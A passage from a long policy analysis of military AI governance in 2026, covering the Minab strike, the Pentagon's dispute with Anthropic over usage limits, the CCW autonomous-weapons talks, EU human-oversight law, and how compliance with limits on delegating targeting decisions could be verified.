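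| I: testing throughout a system's life | An outdated record passed through to the target list | Results of tests that used deliberately outdated records |
| J: safeguards against failure | The software warned its users | Whether users could proceed without responding to a warning |

The United States may have met measures F and J even at Minab. Measure F requires only that defence personnel be able to audit a system, and military investigators evidently reconstructed much of what happened. The warnings about old intelligence look like an appropriate safeguard under measure J, at least on paper. They failed because people could ignore them, and the Declaration does not call on states to prevent that.

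The Pentagon's compliance with Measures E and G looks harder to defend. Officials who dismiss repeated warnings to save time are not taking much care, and staff who trust a program too much have probably not had enough training in its limits. But the Declaration's wording is "appropriate" care and "sufficient" understanding, so the Pentagon could reply that its general standards were adequate and that some people did not follow them. An outsider could not refute this without the training records. Even the full Minab report might not settle it, since an inquiry into one strike may show little about how the rest of the force trains.

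Lewis points to a gap in the measures themselves. He thinks the biggest risk depends less on whether a person or a machine decides than on whether anyone checks the result afterwards. The Declaration requires testing throughout a system's life but does not mention studying who has been killed as a result of the system's recommendations. The A Coruña text recommends reviews after operations, but the United States declined to endorse it about three weeks before the war.

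### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Declaration lets each government judge its own conduct, but in early 2026 the Pentagon had to decide whether to accept limits that someone else could hold it to. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

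In January, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar wording, and the company refused on 26 February. The war on Iran began on 28 February. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. This chronology comes from the court's opinion, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises.

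The government's position has some merit. Elected officials, unlike software companies, answer to voters for how a country fights, and commanders may reasonably worry about a supplier that could change or restrict a model during a war. The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic replies that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. If the Pentagon had objected only to the terms, it could have bought another company's model without declaring Anthropic a risk.

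In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unlawful. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the main designation by two votes to one, with the majority finding "ample support" for it. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and no decision is known as of 5 December.

The dispute does not show that the Pentagon broke the Declaration. None of the ten measures prohibits autonomous weapons, and "any lawful use" is close to the Declaration's approach, which relies on the law and leaves most other choices to the state. Anthropic's two limits covered far fewer uses than the Declaration does, but they were specific, and a party outside the government could have tried to enforce them. The dispute and the administration's rejection of any UN control over AI suggest that the administration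 objects less to restrictions than to letting anyone else enforce them. In its June 2026 memorandum, it still tells national security agencies to test their systems and train their staff.

### Empty promises or slow change

The Minab case supports the view that the texts are empty without reporting. The United States had written the principles, had relevant policies and had built at least some of the safeguards. By its own officials' accounts, the system still failed, and nine months later the public had no official explanation. Hudson argues that American forces have no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. An article in Lawfare argues instead that the military already has the tools to use AI responsibly but lacks the institutional commitment. If so, a longer list of measures would have made little difference, but a duty to report might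 have exposed the cuts to civilian-harm staff before the war.

But one disaster cannot show that the principles never work, because if training or a legal review kept another school off the target list, nobody outside the armed forces would know. The United States in 2026 is also a poor test of endorsement, since its government had stopped promoting the Declaration. Countries whose governments still support the texts would be a fairer test.

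In most of those countries, any effect would appear first in procurement rather than in combat. Most of the states that UNIDIR consulted expect to buy military AI from abroad rather than develop it, so their main chance to apply the principles comes when they write a contract. Afina reports that participants in the exercise wanted suppliers to provide information about training data, clear liability after a sale, and screens that show commanders the likely civilian harm and the source of the data. For the officer with the list of buildings, a screen showing when someone last verified each entry could matter more than another statement about human responsibility, although warnings of that kind were not enough at Minab.

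Contracts and training courses take years to change, and the first REAIM text dates only from 2023, so supporters can fairly ask for patience. But they should also say what evidence would show they are wrong. If endorsement matters, endorsing states that had no policy before 2023 should be adopting testing and training rules sooner than similar states that did not endorse, and officers should be using those rules when they review targets. So far, the only evidence of new strategies and legal reviews in such states comes from the governments themselves, and there is no evidence that these changes have led an officer to reject a target.

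## The autonomous weapons talks as a test of turning principles into rules

The autonomous weapons talks in Geneva are the closest test of whether states will turn agreed principles on human responsibility into rules. The CCW experts accepted such principles in 2019, more than three years before the first REAIM summit. In September 2026 they agreed on a much fuller text, but in November the CCW's parties could not agree to negotiate a binding version of it.

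### From guiding principles to a draft text

Under the 2019 principles, humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and people remain responsible for decisions to use them. Every government could accept these principles because they did not rule out any particular weapon. Many states then came to favour two tiers of rules, as Bruun and colleagues describe. The first tier would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and the second would restrict all the others. States disagreed about which weapons belonged in which tier.

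In 2023 the parties asked the experts to draft elements of an instrument, whether binding or not. The experts had 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a working draft, called the "rolling text", at the second session of 2024 and revised it as states commented. It included a section on prohibitions and regulations.

Much of the argument was about definitions. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted the text to cover only "lethal" weapons, while most states feared that this would exempt weapons that injure people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the text to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets. New Zealand, the United Kingdom and others thought that selecting a target already included identifying it, and that adding "identify" could exclude some weapons.

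By September 2026 more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the CCW's 128 parties among them. That narrow majority might have been enough to begin negotiations if the CCW made decisions by vote.

The consensus rule gives a single state power over procedure as well as substance. In 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the other parties restricted observers, so they held their annual meeting informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said Russia used the same tactic at the Review Conference in November 2026, this time over the EU's right to speak (quoted in Deen, 2026,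 *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). The parties never adopted an agenda.

### The September text

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to the chair's statement in the United Nations' machine-generated transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. News agencies dated the agreement to the following day because the talks ran overnight. The chair called the result "monumental".

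The fullest public summary of the report is a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The experts kept the narrower definition, which covers only weapons that can kill and that identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention. They kept the main measures from the 2025 draft, such as limits on a weapon's targets, duration and area, and also called for measures against automation bias.

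The definition excludes any attack in which the person planning or carrying it out chooses the specific target and the timing, so it does not cover an attack on a building that the officer approves from the program's list.

The United States and Russia reportedly had important passages removed in the last 15 hours. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) summarises a Washington Post report based on anonymous sources. By this account, the two delegations deleted wording that required weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" way, and provisions on ethics and on human review of targets selected by AI. Each reportedly brought about ten legal experts to a closed meeting, nearly twice as many people as other delegations, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. The State Department and the Russian foreign ministry did not respond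 to the newspaper's questions.

Public statements give this some support. A week later, Austria's delegate told a preparatory meeting that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Austria did not name the delegations. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC also noted that a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had wide support but was not included in the final text.

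But in early 2026 some participants were already complaining that the draft lacked agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will. The last-minute changes in September therefore seem to have finished a weakening of that language that had begun months earlier, perhaps as the chair looked for a text that everyone could accept.

The softer requirement that survived, as the chair told the preparatory meeting, was that people must be able to understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. This is harder to check than predictability. Engineers can test a drone a thousand times and count how often it attacks something other than its permitted types of target, but there is no similar test of whether a commander understands the drone.

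The loss of the human review provision matters more for the wider military AI talks, because that provision was the closest to the officer's situation. Even a weak requirement would have given states a rule to strengthen later.

Russia's statement at the preparatory meeting helps to explain why some passages survived and others did not. The Russian delegate called human control an important element in complying with humanitarian law, but said states should decide the "specific forms and methods" of that control for themselves. A government with this view can accept any principle about human responsibility, as long as nobody else defines what the government must do to meet it.

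### The October vote

Austria and a varied group of states sponsored a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons each year from 2023 to 2025. The 2023 resolution led to a report by the secretary-general, and the 2024 resolution led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, in which 96 states took part. Delegates could discuss the use of these weapons by police and their spread to armed groups, subjects that get little attention in the CCW talks, which focus on humanitarian law.

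On 29 October 2026 the First Committee approved a fourth resolution, which called on the CCW's parties to move on to negotiating an instrument. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained.

The 163 governments that voted yes may not all want a treaty now. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 governments supported legally binding rules in Geneva. Some of the 163 may prefer a non-binding instrument, and others are not parties to the CCW, so they would have no say in its decision.

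### What the Review Conference decided

The parties had several proposals before them when they met on 16 November. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on the subject, had proposed a draft protocol by 2028, a year later than a group of seven countries wanted (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
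|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Peru's ambassador | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The American delegation argued that states could revise a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The first point is fair, because treaties are slow to amend. But states can also weaken a non-binding document easily, and the September text had just lost several safeguards in a single night.

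A clear majority backed Peru's proposal early in the week, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but its account of the last night is the most detailed one available:

1. By Friday afternoon, 20 November, the proposed "protocol" had become a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.
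2. During the night it became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
3. At about 2 a.m. the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
4. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 the first had become "elaborate" and the second had gone.

The final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11, sets out most of what was agreed. According to 日本時事新聞, the expert group will develop an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature". The instrument is to specify how the principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement them. Whether it will be binding remains undecided. The group must report to the parties' meeting in 2028 and recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

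The new mandate is to draft an instrument in two years, while the previous one was to draft elements of an instrument in three. The parties also formally endorsed the September text, so Deen's description of the result as a "dead end" is too bleak. The Reuters headline, about talks "aiming to regulate" the weapons by 2028, is too generous, because 2028 is the deadline for a report and the parties would still have to adopt any instrument. AP's description of a softened agreement to keep talking for two more years is closer, though it understates the drafting work.

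The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" may matter less than the hours diplomats spent on it suggest, because delegates will still negotiate each sentence of a draft. The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" is more serious, since the group could now fulfil its mandate by producing a guide to existing law, without prohibiting anything.

A binding protocol in 2028 looks unlikely. The group adopts its report by consensus, so either the United States or Russia can block a recommendation for one. The CCW's parties usually meet in November and President Trump's term runs until January 2029, so American policy will probably be much the same when they decide.

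### What carries over to military AI in general

The same governments resist firmer rules in both sets of talks. Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against both the 2025 resolution on military AI and the 2026 resolution on autonomous weapons. China voted for the first and abstained on the second. Its votes fit the suspicion that it is more willing to support UN discussion of military AI than a rule. The United Kingdom, which has endorsed every REAIM text, asked in September for a new CCW mandate that could "command broad support" but did not call for a binding one. A government can evidently endorse principles of responsible use without wanting them in a treaty.

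The arguments are also much the same. Russia and the United States say existing law is sufficient and prefer to let each state decide how people should control its systems. If the structured dialogue on military AI produces a draft that requires predictable systems or human review of targets, its sponsors should expect the same objections that led to the removal of those words in Geneva.

In other ways the autonomous weapons talks had advantages over the wider talks on military AI. They concern a class of weapons that states have now characterised, whereas military AI includes everything from payroll programs to missile warning. The experts had also worked on their subject for about a decade, while the General Assembly's exchanges on military AI have so far lasted three days.

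The CCW was designed to let states add protocols on particular weapons, which gives them a ready procedure for making a rule binding. They used it in 1995 to prohibit blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in war, and 111 states had joined that protocol by May 2026. No comparable treaty exists for targeting software, so to make binding rules for it, states would have to create one or fit the software into a treaty written for weapons.

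The wider talks do have one advantage, since no single government could stop the General Assembly from recommending a standard on decision-support systems.

### The case for leaving the CCW

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the CCW, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on landmines without banning them. Canada then invited governments that wanted a ban to negotiate separately, and they signed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines in December 1997. In 2006 the CCW's parties failed to open negotiations on a ban on cluster munitions. Norway then started a similar process, which produced a treaty in 2008. Each process took less than two years, which is about how much time the CCW experts now have for writing a report.

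States could also negotiate through the General Assembly, which can adopt a treaty by vote. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, but the Assembly adopted the same text by vote within a week. An Assembly process would include the UN members that are not parties to the CCW, and could cover police use of autonomous weapons. A separate conference of willing states would include fewer states but could probably agree on stricter rules.

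The usual reply is that a treaty without the main military powers would bind few of the countries that make and use these weapons. 日本時事新聞 makes this argument from Japan's position. China, North Korea and Russia declined to support the October resolution, as did Japan's ally, the United States. If Japan joined a treaty that these countries rejected, it would accept limits that its neighbours did not.

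The history of the two earlier treaties partly supports this. The United States, Russia, China and India joined neither, and in 2023 the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine. Members can also leave. In 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to withdraw from the landmine treaty because of the danger from Russia. Governments in their position might be just as reluctant to give up autonomous drones.

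But the treaties also influenced some countries that didn't join them. The United States hardly used anti-personnel mines for about thirty years after the 1991 Gulf War, although it never joined the treaty banning them. The stigma that the treaty attached to mines probably contributed, along with the kinds of war that American forces were fighting. A treaty on autonomous weapons could affect non-members more directly if its members stopped their companies from selling components or software for prohibited systems to anyone.

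The reply also overstates what the CCW can offer. A protocol binds only the states that join it, so the United States and Russia could spend years weakening a text in Geneva and then refuse to join. Governments that stay in the CCW to include the great powers let those powers shape the text with no assurance that they will accept it.

A better objection is that autonomy is harder to ban than landmines. An inspector can recognise a mine, but a drone that needs an operator's approval for each attack may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could turn the first into the second. A treaty negotiated outside the CCW would avoid the veto, but it would still need some way to deal with this problem, such as requiring members to keep records of how each weapon chose its targets.

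Most states still preferred the CCW at the end of 2025, though Bruun and colleagues expected the appeal of other forums to depend on what the expert group achieved in 2026. Rauf now thinks a separate process will depend on whether the next two years of drafting produce anything meaningful and, if they don't, whether the majority is willing to move to one. The expert group meets again from 1 to 5 March 2027, and its chair will report on progress to the parties that November. If the draft still contains no prohibition by then, supporters of a treaty will have little reason to wait for 2028.

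## Whether the principles could become military limits on delegation

A limit on delegation reserves a kind of decision to people, or forbids leaving it to a machine alone. The EU has written such limits into civilian law, with authorities to check compliance and fines for violations. The military texts contain nothing comparable, apart from the pledges on nuclear weapons. Some supporters of these texts hope the principles will gradually become binding rules, as those in a few earlier non-binding texts did.

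### What a civilian limit looks like

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. For example, a bank may not normally let a program alone refuse someone a loan. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes that necessary, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

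The rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so the bank could try to avoid it by paying a clerk to approve whatever the program recommended. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. It held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if lenders give it "a determining role" in granting credit, according to its press release *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). It left a German court to decide whether national law contained a valid exception.

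If judges reasoned the same way about targeting, the program's list of buildings might count as the decision whenever officers approved nearly everything on it. Judges are unlikely to rule on targeting under this regulation, because it does not cover national security and lets governments restrict the right for the sake of defence. But the case shows that a court can look beyond formal human approval and ask what determined the result.

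People who think an organisation has broken Article 22 can complain to a data protection authority, sue the organisation and claim compensation. Authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though each country decides whether its authorities can fine public bodies. The European Commission proposed weakening Article 22 as part of a simplification of digital law. A draft compromise among member states left that change out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by a network of digital rights groups.

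Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the amended text, which the European Commission publishes online as *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For most systems, this lets people intervene but does not reserve any decision for them.

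The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Users may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But lawmakers can waive the second check for police, border and asylum authorities, the most likely users of the technology, if they consider a second check disproportionate.

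Organisations that use high-risk systems also have duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that a system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the authorities. Police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a biometric match made after the event. Companies that breach their duties as providers or users face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*.

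None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, delayed them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt until their designs change significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

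Even with standards, human oversight will be difficult to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests are poorly suited to it. An inspector can press a stop button to see whether the machine stops, but can't easily tell whether the person overseeing the machine would press it when needed. The civilian rules are a good guide to what a military limit needs, but they are not yet evidence that human oversight works.

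### What the military texts lack

The table divides the civilian rules into five parts and sets the two most detailed military texts beside them.

| Part | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Political Declaration | A Coruña text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision reserved | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions | Only for some biometric identification | None | None |
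| Person responsible | The organisation that controls the data | The provider, and overseers whom the user appoints | Senior officials for high-consequence systems; otherwise "relevant personnel" | States and individuals, through a clear chain of command |
| Standard of review | A person can intervene, and the individual can contest the result | Overseers can understand, override and stop the system | Trained users "sufficiently understand" the system | Systems "support, not replace" human judgment |
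| Checker | Data protection authorities and courts | Market surveillance authorities | The state's own defence personnel | The state itself |
| Penalty | Fines and compensation | Fines | None | None |

Armed forces do well on the second part because they have ranks, written orders and commanders who answer for their subordinates. Courts can also try people for war crimes under international humanitarian law, whereas the summit texts carry no penalties. But prosecutors usually have to prove that the accused acted deliberately or, in some courts, recklessly. That is difficult when an officer sincerely trusted a program, and no military text makes it an offence to approve a list of buildings without reading it.

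Civilian law also relies on the people affected to complain. Someone who is refused a loan knows it and can ask why. A family living in a suspected command post doesn't know that a program has listed their home, and may be dead before anyone could tell them. A military limit would therefore need someone to look for breaches without waiting for a complaint.

### The argument for growth

HCSS saw the General Assembly's work on military AI as a possible step towards the "gradual institutionalisation of norms". The argument behind this hope has four premises:

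1. The principles are precise enough to become rules.
2. Repeated endorsement can harden them into a treaty, customary law, national law or the standards of an alliance.
3. The states that matter will join.
4. Others can check whether those states comply.

Rival powers need all four for a binding limit that each can trust the other to keep. A national limit needs less, because a parliament can restrict its own armed forces without waiting for Russia or China, and its own inspectors can verify compliance.

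### Writing a principle as a rule

Some of the principles are already close to rules. A defence ministry could implement the A Coruña recommendation on training by forbidding anyone to use a targeting program before passing a test on it. It could write similar rules requiring defined uses, test records and audit trails. Vague wording would not necessarily prevent a principle from becoming a rule. The GDPR doesn't define a "similarly significant" effect, and soldiers have long had to work out what precautions are "feasible" before an attack.

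But vague civilian rules become clearer because regulators and courts apply them to cases, and nobody has that job for the Declaration or the REAIM texts. Governments also chose words such as "appropriate" because they could not agree on anything firmer. Replacing "appropriate care" with a fixed list of checks would reopen that disagreement.

A limit also has to do more than name a decision and reserve it for people. Secretary-General Guterres told the Security Council in September 2025 that humans must always keep authority over "life-and-death decisions", according to the Arms Control Association. Most people would agree, but the phrase leaves unclear whether ranking intelligence reports is such a decision, or whether 86 seconds of an officer's attention counts as authority.

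A government can be more precise at home, where it needs no foreign agreement. Suppose a ministry wrote the following rule for the officer with the list of buildings:

- **Decision reserved:** whether to attack a target that software has recommended.
- **Person responsible:** a named officer with the authority to refuse.
- **Standard of review:** the officer confirms the target from a recent source that the program did not produce, and records which source it was.
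- **Checker:** an inspector outside the chain of command, who can read the logs and reports to parliament.
- **Penalty:** disciplinary action against anyone who skips the check, and suspension of the program if breaches are common.

A rule like this might have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, but only if officers could not dismiss it the way they reportedly dismissed the warnings about old data.

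The ministry would still have to define "recent" for each type of target, because the period should be different for a bridge than for a bus. The rule would also need an exception for troops under fire, which commanders might stretch. The inspector could at least count how often they used it, and a unit that declared an emergency for most of its strikes would have to explain why.

So the first premise is sound for procedures such as training and testing. It is weaker for a limit on delegation, because neither text in the table reserves any decision for people. Adding such a limit would be a new political choice, not a restatement of an earlier one.

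### How endorsement could become law

The most direct way to turn the principles into limits is a treaty. Governments that have repeated a principle for years may find it easier to write it into a binding text, because they have already agreed on the words and tried some of the practices. But repeating a principle does not oblige them to take that step. The CCW parties, for example, kept the 2019 principles but postponed choosing between a binding and a non-binding instrument.

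Customary law forms without a treaty when states follow a practice generally and consistently, and do so because they accept it as law. For example, states exempt a visiting president from arrest because they think the law requires it, which makes the exemption customary law. Rolling out a red carpet is also a consistent practice, but it isn't law because states do it only from courtesy.

A text that calls itself non-binding is weak evidence of the second element of customary law, the belief that a practice is legally required. If a government endorses the Declaration and then trains its operators, the natural explanation is that it thinks training is good policy. Secrecy also weakens the evidence for the first element, state practice, since other states can't accept a practice as law if they don't know about it.

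The best case for custom is that some of these texts also restate existing law. When 159 states voted for the first UN resolution on military AI, they affirmed that international law applies throughout a system's life, and a court could treat that vote as evidence of what they believe the law is. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that General Assembly resolutions can help show such a belief, depending on their content and how states adopted them. But it found that the resolutions condemning nuclear weapons did not establish a ban, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained.

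In deciding whether a rule has become customary international law, the International Court of Justice gives particular weight to the practice of the states most affected by it. For military AI, these would include the countries that build and use the most of it. A state that clearly and persistently objects while a rule is forming is also generally not bound by it, and the United States and Russia have recorded many objections. Custom could perhaps confirm that people remain responsible for AI-assisted attacks, which almost no government disputes, but it is unlikely to produce a standard for how carefully an officer must review a target.

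National law is a better prospect, because soldiers and procurement officials have to follow it whether or not the principle behind it binds their government internationally. But governments can also change these rules without other countries' agreement. A new defence minister can quickly rewrite an order, although repealing a statute usually takes a public debate.

Alliance standards are slightly harder to abandon. NATO turns many of its agreed procedures into standardisation agreements, which members adopt in their own manuals so that their forces can work together. Many members have endorsed both the A Coruña text and the alliance's own AI principles, and in 2023 NATO's review board on data and AI began work on a certification standard. However, NATO decides by consensus, so the United States could block a strict standard. Like any member, it could also decline to apply one or attach reservations.

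### What happened to three earlier texts

The 1963 principles on outer space are the most encouraging precedent. That December the General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration under which no state could claim the Moon and governments were responsible for everything their nationals did in space. Just over three years later, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made most of the declaration binding. Another 1963 resolution had called on states not to place nuclear weapons in orbit, and the treaty made that a binding prohibition too.

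The circumstances were unusually favourable. The text was titled a declaration of *legal* principles, and the American delegation told the UN that it reflected international law. The Soviet delegation promised to respect it too. The two powers had also settled their worst disagreement in 1963, when the Soviet Union, which by then had its own spy satellites, dropped its demand to ban them. Neither side gave up much by keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit, because missiles on the ground were cheaper and more accurate.

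Military AI has almost none of these advantages. The Declaration does not present itself as a statement of law, the United States no longer promotes it, and Russia and China never endorsed it. Armed forces also already use targeting software and value it. The space principles seem to have become law quickly because the two leading powers already agreed on the substance. The space declaration recorded that agreement and gave the treaty's drafters a text to start from, but it's hard to believe that repetition alone would have made the principles law.

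The UN's cyber norms fared differently. In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for state behavior in cyberspace. One is that states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure. On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the experts' report. The same day, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

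The norms remain voluntary, though governments have reaffirmed them several times since. States can cite them when condemning an attack, and diplomats have built on them with a directory of officials to contact in an emergency and, from 2025, plans for a permanent UN forum. In *From Cyberspace to AI*, a study for UNIDIR, Lopez Conte (2026) looks to this experience for lessons on cooperation, accountability and building confidence in military AI. The record supports modest hopes in these areas, but it gives little reason to expect that a voluntary norm will stop a government that sees a military advantage in breaking it.

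The Montreux Document of 2008, on private military and security companies, also stayed non-binding. Seventeen states drew it up, including the United States, China and Iraq, and nearly 60 now support it. It restates existing law on these companies and lists good practices, such as checking guards' backgrounds. A UN working group has discussed a treaty on the subject since 2010 without producing one.

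Yet parts of the Montreux approach became compulsory through national law and government contracts. Companies, governments and campaigners agreed on an industry code in 2010 and later founded an association to monitor compliance. Swiss law now requires security companies that work abroad from Switzerland to join the code, and the Pentagon requires many of its security contractors to meet a related industry standard. A company that does not comply can lose its licence or its customers.

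This is the closest precedent for military AI, because most countries will buy their systems. Under the GDPR, a company that handles data for a customer must give the customer the information needed to show compliance, and must allow audits and inspections. A defence ministry could use this as a model for its contract with the supplier of a targeting program. But the contract would mainly bind the supplier, so it couldn't make an officer check when someone last verified a building, even if it required the program to display that date.

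The precedents therefore only partly support the second premise. Non-binding principles can become law, and they do so fastest when the main powers already agree or when a government can withhold a licence or contract.

### Whether the states that matter would join

Which states need to agree depends on the kind of limit. European governments are enough for a rule on how European armies buy software, but a rule meant to slow down targeting in a war between great powers would be hard to make work without the United States, China and Russia.

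Supporters can point out that positions change. The United States wrote the Declaration under one president and lost interest in it under the next, so a third might revive it. The Soviet Union's reversal on spy satellites shows that even a rival power can drop a central objection when its interests shift. Meanwhile, current endorsers could influence outsiders. If several large customers demanded the same audit functions, a supplier might build them into every copy of its program, including copies sold to countries that had not endorsed the Declaration.

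Recent evidence suggests that the principles are less likely to become military limits. RSIS treats endorsement of a summit text as a measure of how far states are willing to limit military AI, and by that measure their willingness fell in 2026. Vestner and Cleobury cite the great powers' reluctance to make rules together as one reason a single UN forum would be difficult to achieve. Governments give different reasons for refusing to endorse the texts, but there is also a simple military incentive to refuse. An army that spends half an hour on each target will attack fewer targets in a day than one that spends a minute, and it may fear losing the war as a result.

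That incentive is strongest against rules that slow down every strike. Militaries might more readily accept a rule that barely slowed them. Commanders don't want to waste missiles on outdated targets, so they might accept a requirement to verify old target records in peacetime. They might also agree to log their systems' recommendations, because they need the logs to correct mistakes. The nuclear pledges fit this pattern, since they reserve for humans a decision that leaders would want to keep anyway.

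The third premise is therefore false at present for a general limit on AI in targeting. It is more plausible for a few narrow limits, but a treaty limited to those would not affect most of the officer's work.

### How anyone could check

Missiles are fairly easy to count because silos take months to build and satellites can see them. Under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons until February 2026, each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year and count the warheads on a missile of its choice.

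Software is much harder to inspect. Anyone can copy a program without leaving a trace, or change it an hour after the inspectors leave. The same program may comply with a rule under one setting and break it under another. Reading the code of a modern AI model would not show how it behaves, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers learned in training. A thorough inspection could also reveal the system's weaknesses and its intelligence sources to an enemy.

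A limit on delegation is even harder to verify because it concerns how people use the software. Two air forces could run identical programs on identical computers while one reviewed every target and the other reviewed none. Inspectors would need records to examine how people used the system, in addition to examining the system itself.

| Evidence | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
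| Logs | What the program recommended, who approved it, how long they took and how often they refused | The armed forces write and keep them |
| Test records | Error rates, and how many planted mistakes the reviewers caught | Tests may be easier than combat |
| Incident reports | Whether a force investigates mistaken strikes and changes its methods | Forces may not notice or admit mistakes |
| Exchanges of doctrine | Which decisions the rules reserve to people | Practice may differ from the manual |

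The logs would be the most useful. If they showed that officers approved 99% of targets in under 20 seconds each, a government would struggle to claim that it had a serious system of review. Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every entry. If 5% of approvals broke the rule, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, because the chance of missing them all is 0.95^60, or about 5%. If only 1% broke it, the sample would have to be about 300 for the same chance. Either number is manageable even for a war with more than 13,000 strikes.

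A military could falsify its logs. Cryptographic hashing partly guards against this. A computer calculates a short code from a file, and if anyone alters the file, the code no longer matches. The military could give a neutral body the code for each day's log while keeping the log secret. If an inquiry later examined a day's strikes, the neutral body could recalculate the code from the log and check whether anyone had changed the records since it was first calculated.

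This would make it much harder to alter the record of a strike after learning that it had hit a school, and it might deter some carelessness. It would not prove that the entries were true when they were made, or that the air force had no undeclared second system, so it would achieve less than verifying a treaty.

Who sees the evidence matters as much as its quality. Rival powers are unlikely to show each other logs from an ongoing war. Allies might, since they already share intelligence and plan operations together. Within a state, a parliamentary committee or an independent inspector could see more than any foreigner, as intelligence oversight bodies already do in several countries. The fourth premise is therefore reasonable within a state, may hold among allies, and is weak between rivals.

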